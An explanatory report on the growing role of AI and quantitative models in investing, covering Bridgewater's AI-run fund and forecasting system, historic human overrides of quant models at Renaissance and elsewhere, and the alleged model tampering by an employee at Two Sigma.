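Of the Dutch firms, 78% had no plans to introduce agents within a year, and 89% had no formal policy on them. In the European survey, agents with access to outside tools accounted for 17% of the uses, mostly internal ones. Both surveys took place in 2025, so neither covers the agents that were trading with real money by mid-2026.

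### How many firms share the same suppliers

The surveys are also relevant to Gensler's fear that many firms will come to depend on the same model. In ESMA's survey, three quarters of firms named Microsoft (47%), OpenAI (20%) or Amazon (8%) as their main outside provider of AI infrastructure. Only 8% of the providers that firms named were based in the EU. In the Netherlands, 94% of the firms using AI relied on general-purpose models and 68% ran their AI on commercial cloud services.

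If one of these suppliers has an outage, many firms lose the same tools at once. It is less clear that sharing a supplier would lead them to make the same trades, because Microsoft can host unrelated models for two firms, and the firms in ESMA's survey had developed 43% of their models themselves. Similar trading is a more realistic worry for generative AI, where 81% of uses relied on commercial models.

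Leung and colleagues compared the trades of 2,698 AI-using funds from 2022 to mid-2024 with those of similar funds that didn't use AI, to see whether the AI-using funds traded more alike. When the other funds in its group raised their combined holding of an asset by 10%, a typical AI-using fund raised its own by about 1.8%, compared with 1.4% for a fund that didn't use AI. The AI-using funds therefore traded slightly more alike, and the effect came from funds that used AI for the same purpose.

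In stressed markets, funds that used AI to predict what assets were worth slightly increased their risky holdings, while those that used it to gauge market sentiment cut theirs by about 11%. This split slightly eases the concern that every AI fund would sell at once, but the funds gauging sentiment still sold far more than funds without AI. Shared suppliers can't fully explain these results, since most of these funds used AI to predict prices with quantitative models and the study didn't record who had built them.

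### Do machines already run the market?

People were claiming well before ChatGPT that machines run most of the stock market. These claims are often based on trading volume, which is a poor measure of who allocates capital because a high-frequency trading firm can make thousands of trades in a day and hold no shares by the evening.

Index funds' share of the whole stock market is a better measure than their share of the money in funds. They owned only 19% of the US market at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015, although they may hold most of the money in US share funds. Active funds owned another 11%. Individuals, pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and other investors owned the rest.

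Even if every hedge fund in the world were systematic and owned only US shares, hedge funds and index funds together would hold less than half of the US market. ICI's figures imply that the market is worth about $70 trillion, since US share funds held $21.4 trillion and owned about 30% of it. The hedge funds' $5.64 trillion would be 8% of the market, bringing the total with index funds to 27%. Using the $13.8 trillion figure, which includes borrowed money, raises the total to 39%. The assumption is far from realistic, since hedge funds also hold bonds, currencies and foreign shares.

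ICI's 19% doesn't include the private accounts through which many pension funds and insurers track an index, so the true share of the market that follows an index is higher. If it is much higher, nearly half of the US stock market could plausibly be invested according to written rules.

Funds run by a learned model hold little money by comparison. Even if such funds worldwide held a hundred times what ESMA's figures imply for the EU, they would have €65 billion, or about 0.1% of the value of the US stock market. The larger unknown is how much money learned models direct inside ordinary quant funds such as AQR's, because none of these counts separates it from the money that follows written rules.

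## How Bridgewater moved from written rules to rules made by a machine

Bridgewater is one of the few firms that keep money directed by learned models separate from money that follows written rules. Its main fund, Pure Alpha, relies on rules that people developed over decades. A much smaller fund, which opened to clients in 2024, invests using logic generated by AI. Greg Jensen runs both funds.

### Rules on a yellow legal pad

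Bridgewater's first system for trading bonds, from 1980, was a set of rules handwritten on yellow legal paper. In a talk that 华尔街见闻 published in Chinese translation, Brendan McManus, who leads the firm's applied AI team, traced Ray Dalio's practice of writing down the reasoning behind each trade to these notes. The firm later coded its rules into what it calls an "expert system", in which computers apply people's understanding of cause and effect.

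One of the rules was that Pure Alpha bet against a country's currency if interest rates there fell, according to *How Does the World's Largest Hedge Fund Really Make Its Money?* (2023), an extract from New York Times reporter Rob Copeland's critical book about the firm.

Suppose a $1 billion fund sells a currency short when the country's central bank has cut its interest rate over the past six months. For every percentage point of the cut, it sells an amount worth 2% of the fund. If a central bank cuts from 4% to 3%, the fund's program sells $20 million of that currency. If US rates are also 3%, the interest the fund pays on the borrowed currency cancels what it earns on the dollars. The fund then makes $1 million if the currency falls by 5% and loses $1 million if it rises by 5%.

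A colleague reads the rule and objects that inflation in that country fell from 5% to 2% over the same six months. Savers there used to lose about 1% a year after inflation and now gain about 1%, so the currency is more attractive to hold despite the cut. She replaces "interest rate" with "interest rate minus inflation", which has risen by two points, and the program no longer sells. Anyone at the firm could have followed her argument, and the program will apply the new rule to every other country without another meeting.

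Dalio tried to codify management in the same way. His *Principles* lists hundreds of rules for how people should think and work together, including one against treating all opinions as equally valuable. By Bridgewater's public account, employees who had predicted accurately gained more influence over time, and the firm invested more of its clients' money in their ideas. This works like the currency rule, but uses a person's track record instead of the interest rate.

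According to the notes to *IL22*, a podcast interview with Copeland, his book describes a rigged feedback system that kept Dalio permanently at the top. Even without rigging, it is harder to write rules for judging people than for trading currencies. A bad trading rule eventually loses money, because currencies rise or fall regardless of what Bridgewater's staff think of them. But a rule that ranks colleagues depends partly on what they are willing to say about one another, and they may not want to upset the founder.

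### How far the rules really governed

At a charity event in 2015, Dalio told the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman that about 99% of Bridgewater's trading was automated. Copeland's account, which draws on hundreds of interviews with people in and around the firm, is very different. He writes that fewer than a fifth of the roughly 2,000 employees worked on investments or related research, and that only about ten people, known as the Circle of Trust, saw how the firm actually traded. Only Dalio's opinion really counted among them. A new rule needed the unanimous approval of Dalio, Jensen and Bob Prince, the other chief investment officer, but Jensen and Prince did not often go against Dalio.

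Lawyers for Dalio and the firm denied that he called the shots, saying "the system makes the decision 98 percent of the time". Bridgewater has rejected the book's claims, as Spear's notes in its review.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Copeland himself writes that Dalio largely ran Pure Alpha through if-then rules. Someone who controls which rules exist decides a great deal without intervening in individual trades, and the 98% figure would not reflect that. The figure also doesn't measure how much money was involved in the other 2%. In a fund that makes 1,000 trades a year, 2% is 20 trades, and they could be the 20 largest. The trading records that would settle the matter are private. SEC staff studied the firm closely after the Madoff fraud, but according to Copeland they mainly wanted to know that it really invested its clients' money, and cared much less about how.

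There is more agreement that the rules became less effective. Pure Alpha II, a version of the main fund, returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, according to *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026). Copeland argues that cheap computers let any trader program rules, so rivals caught up with Dalio's discoveries and then passed them. Gradient Flow, in its review of the book, also blames the rules' failure to evolve. Written rules improve only as fast as people rewrite them, and at Bridgewater three men had to agree on each change.

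### The artificial investment associate

According to Bridgewater's summary of a profile of the firm, Jensen says it has pursued an artificial investor since 2012, in which computers generate the insights as well as represent them. In 2018 the firm hired Jasjeet Sekhon, a statistician and Yale professor, as chief scientist for the project. It later set up a separate lab, AIA Labs. AIA stands for "artificial investment associate", after the firm's human investment associates.

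The lab began testing its strategy in late 2023 with about $100 million from Pure Alpha. *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reports that the fund started trading on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. It uses Bridgewater's own technology, and the plan was to add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had a financial reason to speak well of their technology, but he also said that language models hallucinate and don't know what greed and fear are.

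Bridgewater uses the machine to find reasons for investing. "The big jump here is using machine intelligence to generate the alpha," Jensen told Basak. In its 2025 risk notice for the strategy, the firm said that AIA uses AI tools "to generate the investment logic". People help manage risk, obtain data and execute trades.

In the currency example, one person wrote the rule and another saw that it ignored inflation. A system like AIA would look for the conditions itself. It might find that rate cuts weaken a currency only when the country imports most of its energy, even if nobody at the firm had thought so. People would still check the inflation figures, limit the size of the position and place the order. But the colleague who used to read the rule and object to it would now need an explanation from the system.

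Bridgewater says its systems set out their reasoning in a form that people can question. It also says that explanations make the systems better as well as easier to check, because they help researchers find errors. An explained forecast is much better than an unexplained one, but the explanation is still weaker than the legal pad, where the written words were the rule itself. A model's explanation is separate output, and it can be persuasive without matching the process that produced the forecast.

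The 2025 notice also warns that the output of AI tools will inevitably contain some error, possibly material, and that some defects may be discovered only after the tools are in use. Lawyers write such notices to cover every possibility, so the warning is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. Bridgewater's newer notice omits the sentence about investment logic and says the firm "may" use AI tools directly for investment decisions, where the old one said it "will". The new notice covers the whole firm rather than one strategy, which probably explains the softer wording.

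Neither Basak's report nor the notices specify whether anyone approves AIA's trades one by one. A trader who helps with execution may be able to refuse an order, or may only decide how to split it up. Jensen said investors often asked him how he would prevent the machine from getting out of control, and the answer depends a good deal on whether traders can refuse its orders.

### How the AIA Forecaster turns news into a probability

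Bridgewater keeps AIA's trading logic secret, but it has published a system that does one part of an investor's work, which is to judge how likely an event is. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how it answers a yes-or-no question about the future:

1. Ten AI agents work on the question separately. Each searches the news, reads what it finds and uses that to decide what to look up next. It finishes with a probability and the reasoning behind it.
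2. The system averages the ten probabilities. A single run is unreliable, because an agent may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (how often such things usually happen).
3. A supervisor agent reads the ten lines of reasoning, picks out the disagreements and runs its own searches to resolve them. Its new probability replaces the average only if it has high confidence in the change.
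4. A formula called Platt scaling pushes the result away from 50%, because language models hedge too much. It raises the odds to the power of 1.73, so that 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%.

The third step works only because the supervisor can search. When a supervisor without search read the ten forecasts and wrote its own, it did worse than the plain average, partly because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. People chose the rule in the fourth step. The researchers took the 1.73 from earlier academic work and kept it fixed to avoid tuning the system to the test.

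They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, averaged over all questions. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

| Test | AIA Forecaster | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark | 0.108 | Superforecasters 0.111; general public 0.145 |
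| 1,610 questions from prediction markets | 0.126 | Market price 0.111 |
| 64 live prediction markets | 0.100 | Market price 0.111 |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The system's lead over them on ForecastBench is too small to be statistically significant, so Alur and colleagues claim only that it matched them.

The main objection to this result is that the comparison was retrospective. The system forecast events whose outcomes were already known. It was instructed to search only older news, but search engines sometimes return pages that reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked information. They used a language model to detect leaks, and the system's score barely changed when they removed everything it flagged. But in a manual check of 502 searches, the detector caught 16 leaks and missed nine.

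A live test avoids leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet. But only 64 of the live markets had closed when the researchers counted, too few to distinguish the system's score from the market's. All 64 closed within two weeks of the first forecasts, and the test included no superforecasters. In live tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, teams of professional forecasters outscored teams of the best bots in every quarterly comparison, though those bots were older than Bridgewater's system. The claim that the system matched the best human forecasters is therefore plausible but unproven.

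The second row of the table matters more to an investor, who has to beat the market price. In that test, the largest of the three, the price was clearly more accurate than the AI. Yet a blend of about two thirds market price and one third AI forecast scored 0.106, slightly better than the price alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect. Alur and colleagues did not test whether trading on that information would earn enough to cover its costs. A fund would also have to work out how each event would affect the price of a bond or a currency.

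### Pat, the pocket analyst

Most of Bridgewater's investors use AI through a research assistant called Pat, short for Pocket Analyst Tool. Hundreds of them use it every day. An investor might ask whether a conflict in the Middle East is likely to cause another oil shock like those of the past, and Pat finds the data, analyzes it and produces an interactive report within minutes. McManus said in his talk that Pat is not directly involved in how the firm trades, so it counts as AI that only advises.

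Pat consists of two agents. The first discusses the substance of the question with the investor, without mentioning code, until they arrive at a plan in plain language. The plan lists every table of data the analysis will need and how each depends on the others. The second agent turns the plan into code. Ordinary software then checks the code every time, since an agent might skip checking its own work. In the firm's tests, the same plan produced identical code 95% of the time.

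Finding the right data was also difficult, because Bridgewater has billions of data points and many series have similar names. At first Pat picked the right series only about half the time. The team then added a step in which Pat checks each candidate as a researcher would, looking at the currency, how often the figures appear and whether the values look sensible. Accuracy rose to nearly 90%.

Roughly one choice in ten is still wrong, and a program that runs the same way every time will repeat its mistakes. But the investor can read the plan and dispute it, much as with the legal pad. Investors can also press a button to add knowledge Pat should have had. The system writes a test that Pat fails, then changes Pat's instructions until it passes. A person reviews the change before all other users get it. This is much quicker than persuading three chief investment officers to change how Pure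 Alpha trades, though changing how an assistant does research is also a much smaller change.

### Three sizes for one fund

Published figures for the AIA fund's size range from $3.3 billion to more than $5 billion. The best current figure is $4.5 billion, from Sen (2026), in *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*. Three months later, Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) gave a figure slightly above $4.5 billion.

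The $5 billion figure is older and seems to measure the money clients had invested or promised by then. Kumar wrote in January 2026 that the fund "has raised more than $5 billion", and Sen (2025) had called it a $5 billion fund a few days earlier, perhaps on the same basis. If clients had invested $5 billion and left it there, the gains since then would have taken the fund well above that, so either some clients withdrew money or some of the promised money had not arrived.

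The $3.3 billion figure comes from a March 2026 regulatory filing, which *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP* reproduces. It covers a single fund in the Cayman Islands with 14 owners and a minimum investment of $10 million. The other billion or so is probably in other funds or in separate accounts for large clients, since an adviser can run the same strategy in both.

AIA manages $4.5 billion, about 4% of Bridgewater's $102 billion. That is a lot of client money for an AI-run fund, but the firm still earns most of its income from older strategies.

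### Returns beside Pure Alpha

| Period | Pure Alpha | AIA fund | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34% | 11% | Kumar |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | Sen |
| First nine months of 2026 | 18.4% | 16.4% (to 29 September) | Hedgeweek |

All these figures come from unnamed people familiar with the funds. An investor who put $100 into each at the start of 2025 would have had about $159 in Pure Alpha and $129 in the AIA fund by the end of September 2026. Nearly all the gap arose in 2025, when Pure Alpha had its best year ever.

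The AIA fund had returned 13.2% a year since late 2023, according to Hedgeweek. The test inside Pure Alpha began then, so the average seems to include about half a year in which the strategy ran only $100 million. Small sums are easier to trade well because small orders hardly move prices. Calculating backwards from the later returns gives a total return of about 8% or 9% for the strategy up to the end of 2024.

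*Bridgewater* (2026), an article on the German site Finanzen.net, claims in its headline that the AI beats the market but not the firm's own people. The claim about people fits these figures. Whether the AI beats the market depends on which market and period are used, since the S&P 500 was ahead of the AIA fund both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. However, a macro fund isn't meant to match the S&P 500, and clients may value it more for doing well when shares fall, though they have had little chance to see whether it does.

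The returns also don't show which fund invests better, because they don't account for how much risk each fund took. Bridgewater offers versions of Pure Alpha with different levels of risk, and the 34% return came from one of the riskier ones. If the AIA fund took only a third as much risk in 2025, the two funds' returns were about equal relative to their risk.

Pure Alpha is also a poor stand-in for human investors working without AI. Bridgewater says that Pure Alpha uses insights and tools from AIA, and that feedback from experienced investors improves AIA. It expects the boundary between human and machine intelligence to disappear over time. The more this happens, the less a comparison of the two funds will show about whether people or machines are better at investing.

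## Whether people still override the models in systematic funds

People at systematic funds still override their models. The best-known cases are decisions to shrink a whole portfolio in a crisis, while cases of someone vetoing a single trade are much harder to find. That fits the division of labour at Bridgewater's AIA fund, where people help manage risk but the reasons for investing come from the machine.

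A manager could intervene in the three-stock fund in very different ways. After its first trades, the fund holds $4 million of A and $3 million of B. If she is nervous, she could sell half of each, which cuts the risk and requires no opinion about either company. She could refuse the order to buy A because she has heard something worrying about it. Or, after a run of losses, she could lower the model parameter from one fifth to one tenth. That would halve every later forecast, so it is a change of design, though it may come from the same loss of confidence.

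### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quant funds lost money at once, though the rest of the stock market was fairly calm at first. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses between 5% and 30%. Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund had lost about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If price moves followed a bell curve, a single move that large would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so any risk model that assumed a bell curve was badly wrong.

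Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the gap. A share that lagged the average by 10% gets five times the weight of one that lagged by 2%. The simulated strategy had losses similar to those of the real funds that week.

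Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they stress is tentative, is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded cash. Its trades moved prices against funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions and made the losses worse. Prices recovered much of the way on Friday 10 August, and the funds that had cut their positions missed part of the gain. Some of the cuts followed policies that the funds had set in advance, so not all of the week's selling came from people overruling models.

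### The argument at Renaissance

At Renaissance Technologies, the quant firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, people overruled the model. Its Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, in a few days, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016).

Peter Brown, the firm's chief executive, described what happened in a Goldman Sachs (2023) podcast, which the blogger Kris quotes at length in *Notes from RenTec CEO Peter Brown on the GS Podcast*. Brown returned from holiday during the losses and found Simons, Robert Mercer and the head of risk control in his office, staring at screens. Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions sharply. Brown saw that the model was making larger predictions than he had ever seen, and concluded that other funds were dumping similar positions at ridiculous prices. He wanted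 to hold on, or even to buy more. The other three disagreed, so the firm cut its positions, but Brown persuaded them to do it more slowly. Prices then rebounded sharply.

In Greg Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Simons also decides to sell, according to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019). Some people complained afterwards that the gains would have been larger if Simons had left the system alone. He answered, "I'd make the same decision again." In Bloomberg's version, the executives were only about to give in when the market rebounded. Brown was in the room and the book supports his account, so Renaissance almost certainly did sell. Medallion still finished the year up 85.9%.

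The Reformed Broker draws the lesson "Don't mess with the models." Brown's lesson was that a fund should always keep enough in reserve to hold on to its positions. Brown's is better, because the rebound doesn't settle whether cutting positions was a mistake. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its clients' money and borrows to hold $500 million of positions. The positions lose 4%, so the fund loses $20 million, a fifth of its clients' money. The manager can now keep everything or sell half.

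| What happens next (as a share of the positions' original value) | Clients' money if she keeps everything | Clients' money if she sells half |
|---|---|---|
| Another 4% loss, then an 8% gain | $100m | $90m |
| Another 16% loss and no rebound | Nothing | $40m |

The override costs clients $10 million in the first case and saves the fund in the second. Simons had to choose before he knew which case he was in, whereas a fund that had borrowed less could have waited.

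Renaissance had also lost money when nobody intervened. In March 2000, as the dotcom bubble burst, the head of risk control told Brown he was worried about the size of the firm's positions in Nasdaq shares. Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing. The firm then took a string of large losses, and Brown offered to resign for having misjudged the risk. Simons refused, saying the experience had made Brown more valuable.

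### Interventions since 2020

Renaissance now says it intervenes very little. "We just don't interfere with our trading systems," Brown said in 2023, although he said the firm on rare occasions reduces its positions because the model doesn't account for the risk of some event in the world. He described no cases of staff overriding the model to increase a position.

Clients can also intervene by withdrawing their money. Renaissance's three funds for outside investors had their worst year ever in 2020, and investors withdrew a net $10.1 billion between December and the following April, according to The Wealth Advisor (2021). Clients didn't need to understand the models to do this, but withdrawals are a slow form of control, since they came after a year of losses.

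At AQR the question in those years was whether to change the model. Cliff Asness had called for giving cheap shares more weight, and when they slumped he stuck with them, defending the approach on his blog in May 2020. He later told Institutional Investor that he didn't think he had been wrong, though he quoted the industry saying that being early is the same as being wrong. Leaving a losing model alone is also a human decision, and can take more nerve than changing it. Bloomberg reported that AI now helps to set those weights, so AQR has handed over part of a decision about the model that a person used to make.

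Renaissance was tested again in October 2025, when two of its outside funds lost 14.39% and 15.6%, according to Institutional Investor. The first, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, gained 12.65% in November (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*). An investor with $100 in that fund at the end of September would have had about $96 at the end of November, while one who sold at the end of October would have been left with about $86.

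*Renaissance Reconsiders Its "Ignore the Noise" Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*, an undated article on HedgeCo.Net, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Renaissance was exploring changes to its models after swings that the article attributes to meme stocks. These are shares that amateur traders suddenly rush into for reasons that have little to do with the company's business. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't show that Renaissance went on to change its models. The firm gained 6% in October 2026 while many rivals lost money, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, but one good month isn't enough to tell whether the models had changed.

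Trend followers had a bad 2025 as well. Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, reported that quants had new ideas for making the strategy less vulnerable to sudden reversals. Redesigning a strategy after a loss seems to be an ordinary part of the job. It is less dramatic than the other interventions but probably matters most, because a new rule governs every later trade.

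Software can also decide to cut risk across the board, as Simons did in 2007. A volatility-control fund holds fewer shares when prices swing more. A fund aiming for annual volatility of 10% might put half its money in shares when the market's volatility is 20%, and a quarter when it is 40%. Such funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November 2026, while the Nasdaq 100 was moving by 3% to 6% in a day, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. These sales followed from the funds' rules, so a person overriding the software would have had to decide not to sell.

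### Whether overriding helps

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared hedge funds run by people with hedge funds run by models, using data on more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. It classed a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six words or word fragments, such as "algorithm", "model" or "system", and as discretionary if it contained none. It then removed the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources, such as the general rise of the stock market. The last column below shows the remaining return divided by its volatility.

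| Type of fund | Yearly return after adjustment | Volatility | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds earned three times as much as discretionary ones but took twice the risk, and adjusting for that risk removes most of the difference. Harvey and colleagues conclude that investors' lack of confidence in systematic funds is unjustified. All four had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells such funds, but their result is modest and they took sensible precautions, such as including funds that had since closed.

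The study is good evidence that models were no worse than people at running hedge funds in those years, but it can't show whether people should override the models. A fund like Medallion would have counted as systematic throughout August 2007, even on the days when its executives were arguing about how much to sell, so the systematic funds' returns already include the gains and losses from overriding. The word test is also crude, since a manager who rejects half of a model's suggestions may still mention the model in the fund's description. Valuing overrides properly would mean comparing what a firm earned with what its model would have earned without intervention, over many overrides, and only the firms have those records.

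Psychological research gives some reason to expect people to override models too often. Harvey and colleagues link the distrust of systematic funds to "algorithm aversion", which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey illustrated in experiments in 2015. People may abandon a sound algorithm after seeing it make a mistake that they would forgive in a person. A fund manager sees such mistakes every day, because even an excellent model is wrong on nearly half its trades. But the experiments don't show that Simons was wrong to intervene. He was risking a firm that had borrowed heavily, and if he had waited until he was sure the model had failed, it might have been too late to sell.

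### Why overriding gets harder

The simplest obstacle to overriding individual trades is the number of positions. The fastest statistical strategies that Khandani and Lo describe hold hundreds or thousands of securities, for anything from days down to seconds. A person who spent one minute on each of 3,000 orders would need 50 hours. Most vetoes would also make little difference, since refusing to buy one of 3,000 equal positions just before it fell by 30% would save the fund only 0.01%. These limits probably explain the scarcity of single-trade vetoes better than great faith in the models does, although firms also have no reason to publicise the vetoes they make.

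Even the big decisions about whether to override a model are harder when nobody can tell why it makes its forecasts. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated buys more of a share the further it falls behind the others, so anyone can see why its forecasts become extreme in a fire sale. Brown could infer something similar about his own firm's model in 2007. A huge forecast from a deep neural network might mean that a share is a bargain, or it might mean that conditions are unlike anything in the network's training data. Managers can't tell which from the forecast alone, though the two cases call for opposite responses.

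People also have little time to intervene. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a later study that used trading records, found signs of an early burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 in the morning on 1 August. The main burst began when the market opened on 6 August and was over by 1pm. The losses lasted long enough for Brown to land and join the argument, but the selling that set them off would have ended before he left the airport.

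People may also become less able to judge when to override a model. Greg Bond's warning about cognitive surrender applies to investors who already have judgement, but firms may also stop training new ones. Wallstreetcn points out that the junior analyst who looks like a cost today may in a few years be the person who spots an anomaly and challenges the model. Some quant firms never hired for this kind of judgement. Renaissance recruits almost nobody with a background in finance, and Brown says of its staff, "We don't know any economics." They may be excellent at finding faults in the code but unable to judge whether a particular company is worth buying.

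### Bracket22 and Baiont

Bracket22, Brian Kelly's firm of one person and four agents, is small enough for Kelly to decide every trade, so he never has to override the agents. His previous fund, now closed, had seven or eight employees and cost about $5 million a year. He says the agents and their computing cost $30,000 to $40,000, and estimates that he is at least ten times as productive. If that means ten times as many ideas reach him and he works the same hours, he has a tenth of the time to judge each one.

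Kelly also has nobody to argue with. At Renaissance, Brown disagreed with three colleagues who were willing to cut, and persuaded them to cut more slowly. Kelly has an agent called Doocy that attacks every investment case, but Wallstreetcn notes that, unlike a real partner, it bears no consequences for its objections. Kelly can run the firm this way because the money is his own. A manager with outside clients would need a record of who approved each trade and why.

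Baiont Quant, a Chinese hedge fund with $4 billion and about 70 employees, uses AI to mine data, develop strategies and execute trades, and none of the roughly 50 people in its investment and research division came from traditional finance, according to Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*. Its founder, Feng Ji, also runs a start-up called Cosmic Dawn, which is building an operating system to coordinate large numbers of AI agents and control which files they can open and what they can do. Feng plans to use it throughout Baiont, starting mainly with research. Cosmic Dawn hasn't published any code or benchmarks, so outsiders can't yet judge how well these controls work.

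Permissions suit a firm with hundreds of agents much better than Kelly's method does, because nobody has to read everything the agents produce. They also serve a different purpose, since they can stop a research agent from placing an order but don't check whether an order from an agent that is allowed to trade is sensible.

### Limits and off switches

Defenders of systematic investing can argue that people don't need to understand individual trades to stay in control, and this is largely right if the aim is to keep a single fund from failing. A person can halve a portfolio without knowing what is in it. Simons did not need a theory about any company in 2007, and a limit on losses works just as well on a neural network as on a handwritten rule.

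But after a model is switched off, the fund still holds what it bought. If the fund has borrowed heavily, someone still has to sell, and if similar funds are selling too, the sale itself is dangerous. Limits protect best when they keep borrowing low beforehand, which was Brown's point about reserves. Somebody must also decide when to switch the model back on. That requires an understanding of the model that the shutdown didn't, because they have to judge whether it was broken or just unlucky.

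A limit also responds only to what it measures. Someone can secretly alter a model, as an employee did at the quant firm Two Sigma, without triggering an alarm if the model's losses, borrowing and position sizes stay within bounds.

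## Whether a corrupted model would be noticed: the Two Sigma case

According to US authorities, the secret changes at Two Sigma began in November 2021, and the firm did not catch them until August 2023. Two Sigma was already experienced with models. It opened in New York in 2001, manages more than $60 billion and trades on the predictions of a large collection of models, according to Reuters reporter Stempel.

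In January 2025 the SEC settled with Two Sigma over its weak controls, so the SEC's statements about the firm are findings in an agreed order. In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against Jian Wu, the researcher they hold responsible. Their claims about him are still allegations, and he has denied causing the losses.

### A locked file and an open database

A new model at Two Sigma had to pass an approval process before it could influence trades. Its creator tested it, and the firm required its predictions to add something to those the firm already had. Once approved, the model went into use alongside the others.

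In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Two Sigma's models could be changed after the firm had approved them. Two Sigma kept each model's code in a secured file but kept the parameters in a database that many employees could edit. In the three-stock fund, the code would multiply each stock's six-month return by a number stored in the database. Changing that number from one fifth to two fifths would double every forecast, but an inspector who opened the secured file would still find the code the firm had approved.

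Employees warned about this in March 2019. In May 2022 someone overwrote parameters by mistake, which proved them right. Changes went through a ticket system, but nobody reviewed the tickets. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023, more than four years after the first warnings. If the authorities are right about Wu, he had been altering models for about six months by the time of the accident, so a full check of the database then might have exposed him.

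### What the authorities say Wu did

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Wu manipulated at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other models at the firm.

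In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform after release. If so, locking the parameters on the day of approval would not have been enough, because the approval rested on bad evidence. The office also alleges that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

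The alleged motive was pay. Wu earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, by his own account in a court filing, and $23.5 million in 2022. Stempel reports that Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million of performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years.

In the same December 2023 filing, Wu blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's order supports his claim about the controls. If he is also right that such changes were common, the firm had a bigger problem than one dishonest employee, because a suspicious edit is very hard to spot among hundreds of routine ones.

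Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors are also seeking forfeiture of his Manhattan apartment. They described him as a fugitive in September 2025, and he appears not to have been arrested or tried since.

### How a copy passes for a new idea

The database included decorrelation parameters, which remove the part of a new model's forecast that overlaps with existing models' forecasts.

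Suppose an existing model forecasts that a stock will earn 5% more than cash. A new model, before any adjustment, also forecasts 5%, but four of those five points come from information that the existing model already uses. With decorrelation switched on, the new model outputs 1%, and the fund adds the two forecasts to get 6%. With decorrelation switched off, the new model outputs 5%, and the fund gets 10% because it counts the shared information twice. Under the three-stock fund's rule, which sets each weight at ten times the forecast, the holding before limits would rise from 60% of the fund to 100%.

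This also explains how a researcher could profit from copying. The new part of a forecast is usually small and unreliable, while a copy of a good model shares the original's record. A firm that rewards researchers for how much their models contribute would then overpay for the copy. Authorities say Two Sigma used Wu's models more because it believed they were different enough from its others.

Copying also raises a fund's combined risk without changing the risk of any single model, so a report that lists the models one by one would not show the increase. If two equally sized bets each have a risk of 1 and a correlation of ρ, their combined risk is the square root of 2 + 2ρ. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the combined risk from 1.48 to 1.95, or about 31%. A fund that thought it was running at 10% volatility would actually be running at about 13%.

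The effect of correlation on risk grows with the number of models. Fourteen equal bets have a combined risk 5.7 times that of a single bet if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and 13.3 times if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Two Sigma ran many other models, so the effect on its portfolios would have been much smaller.

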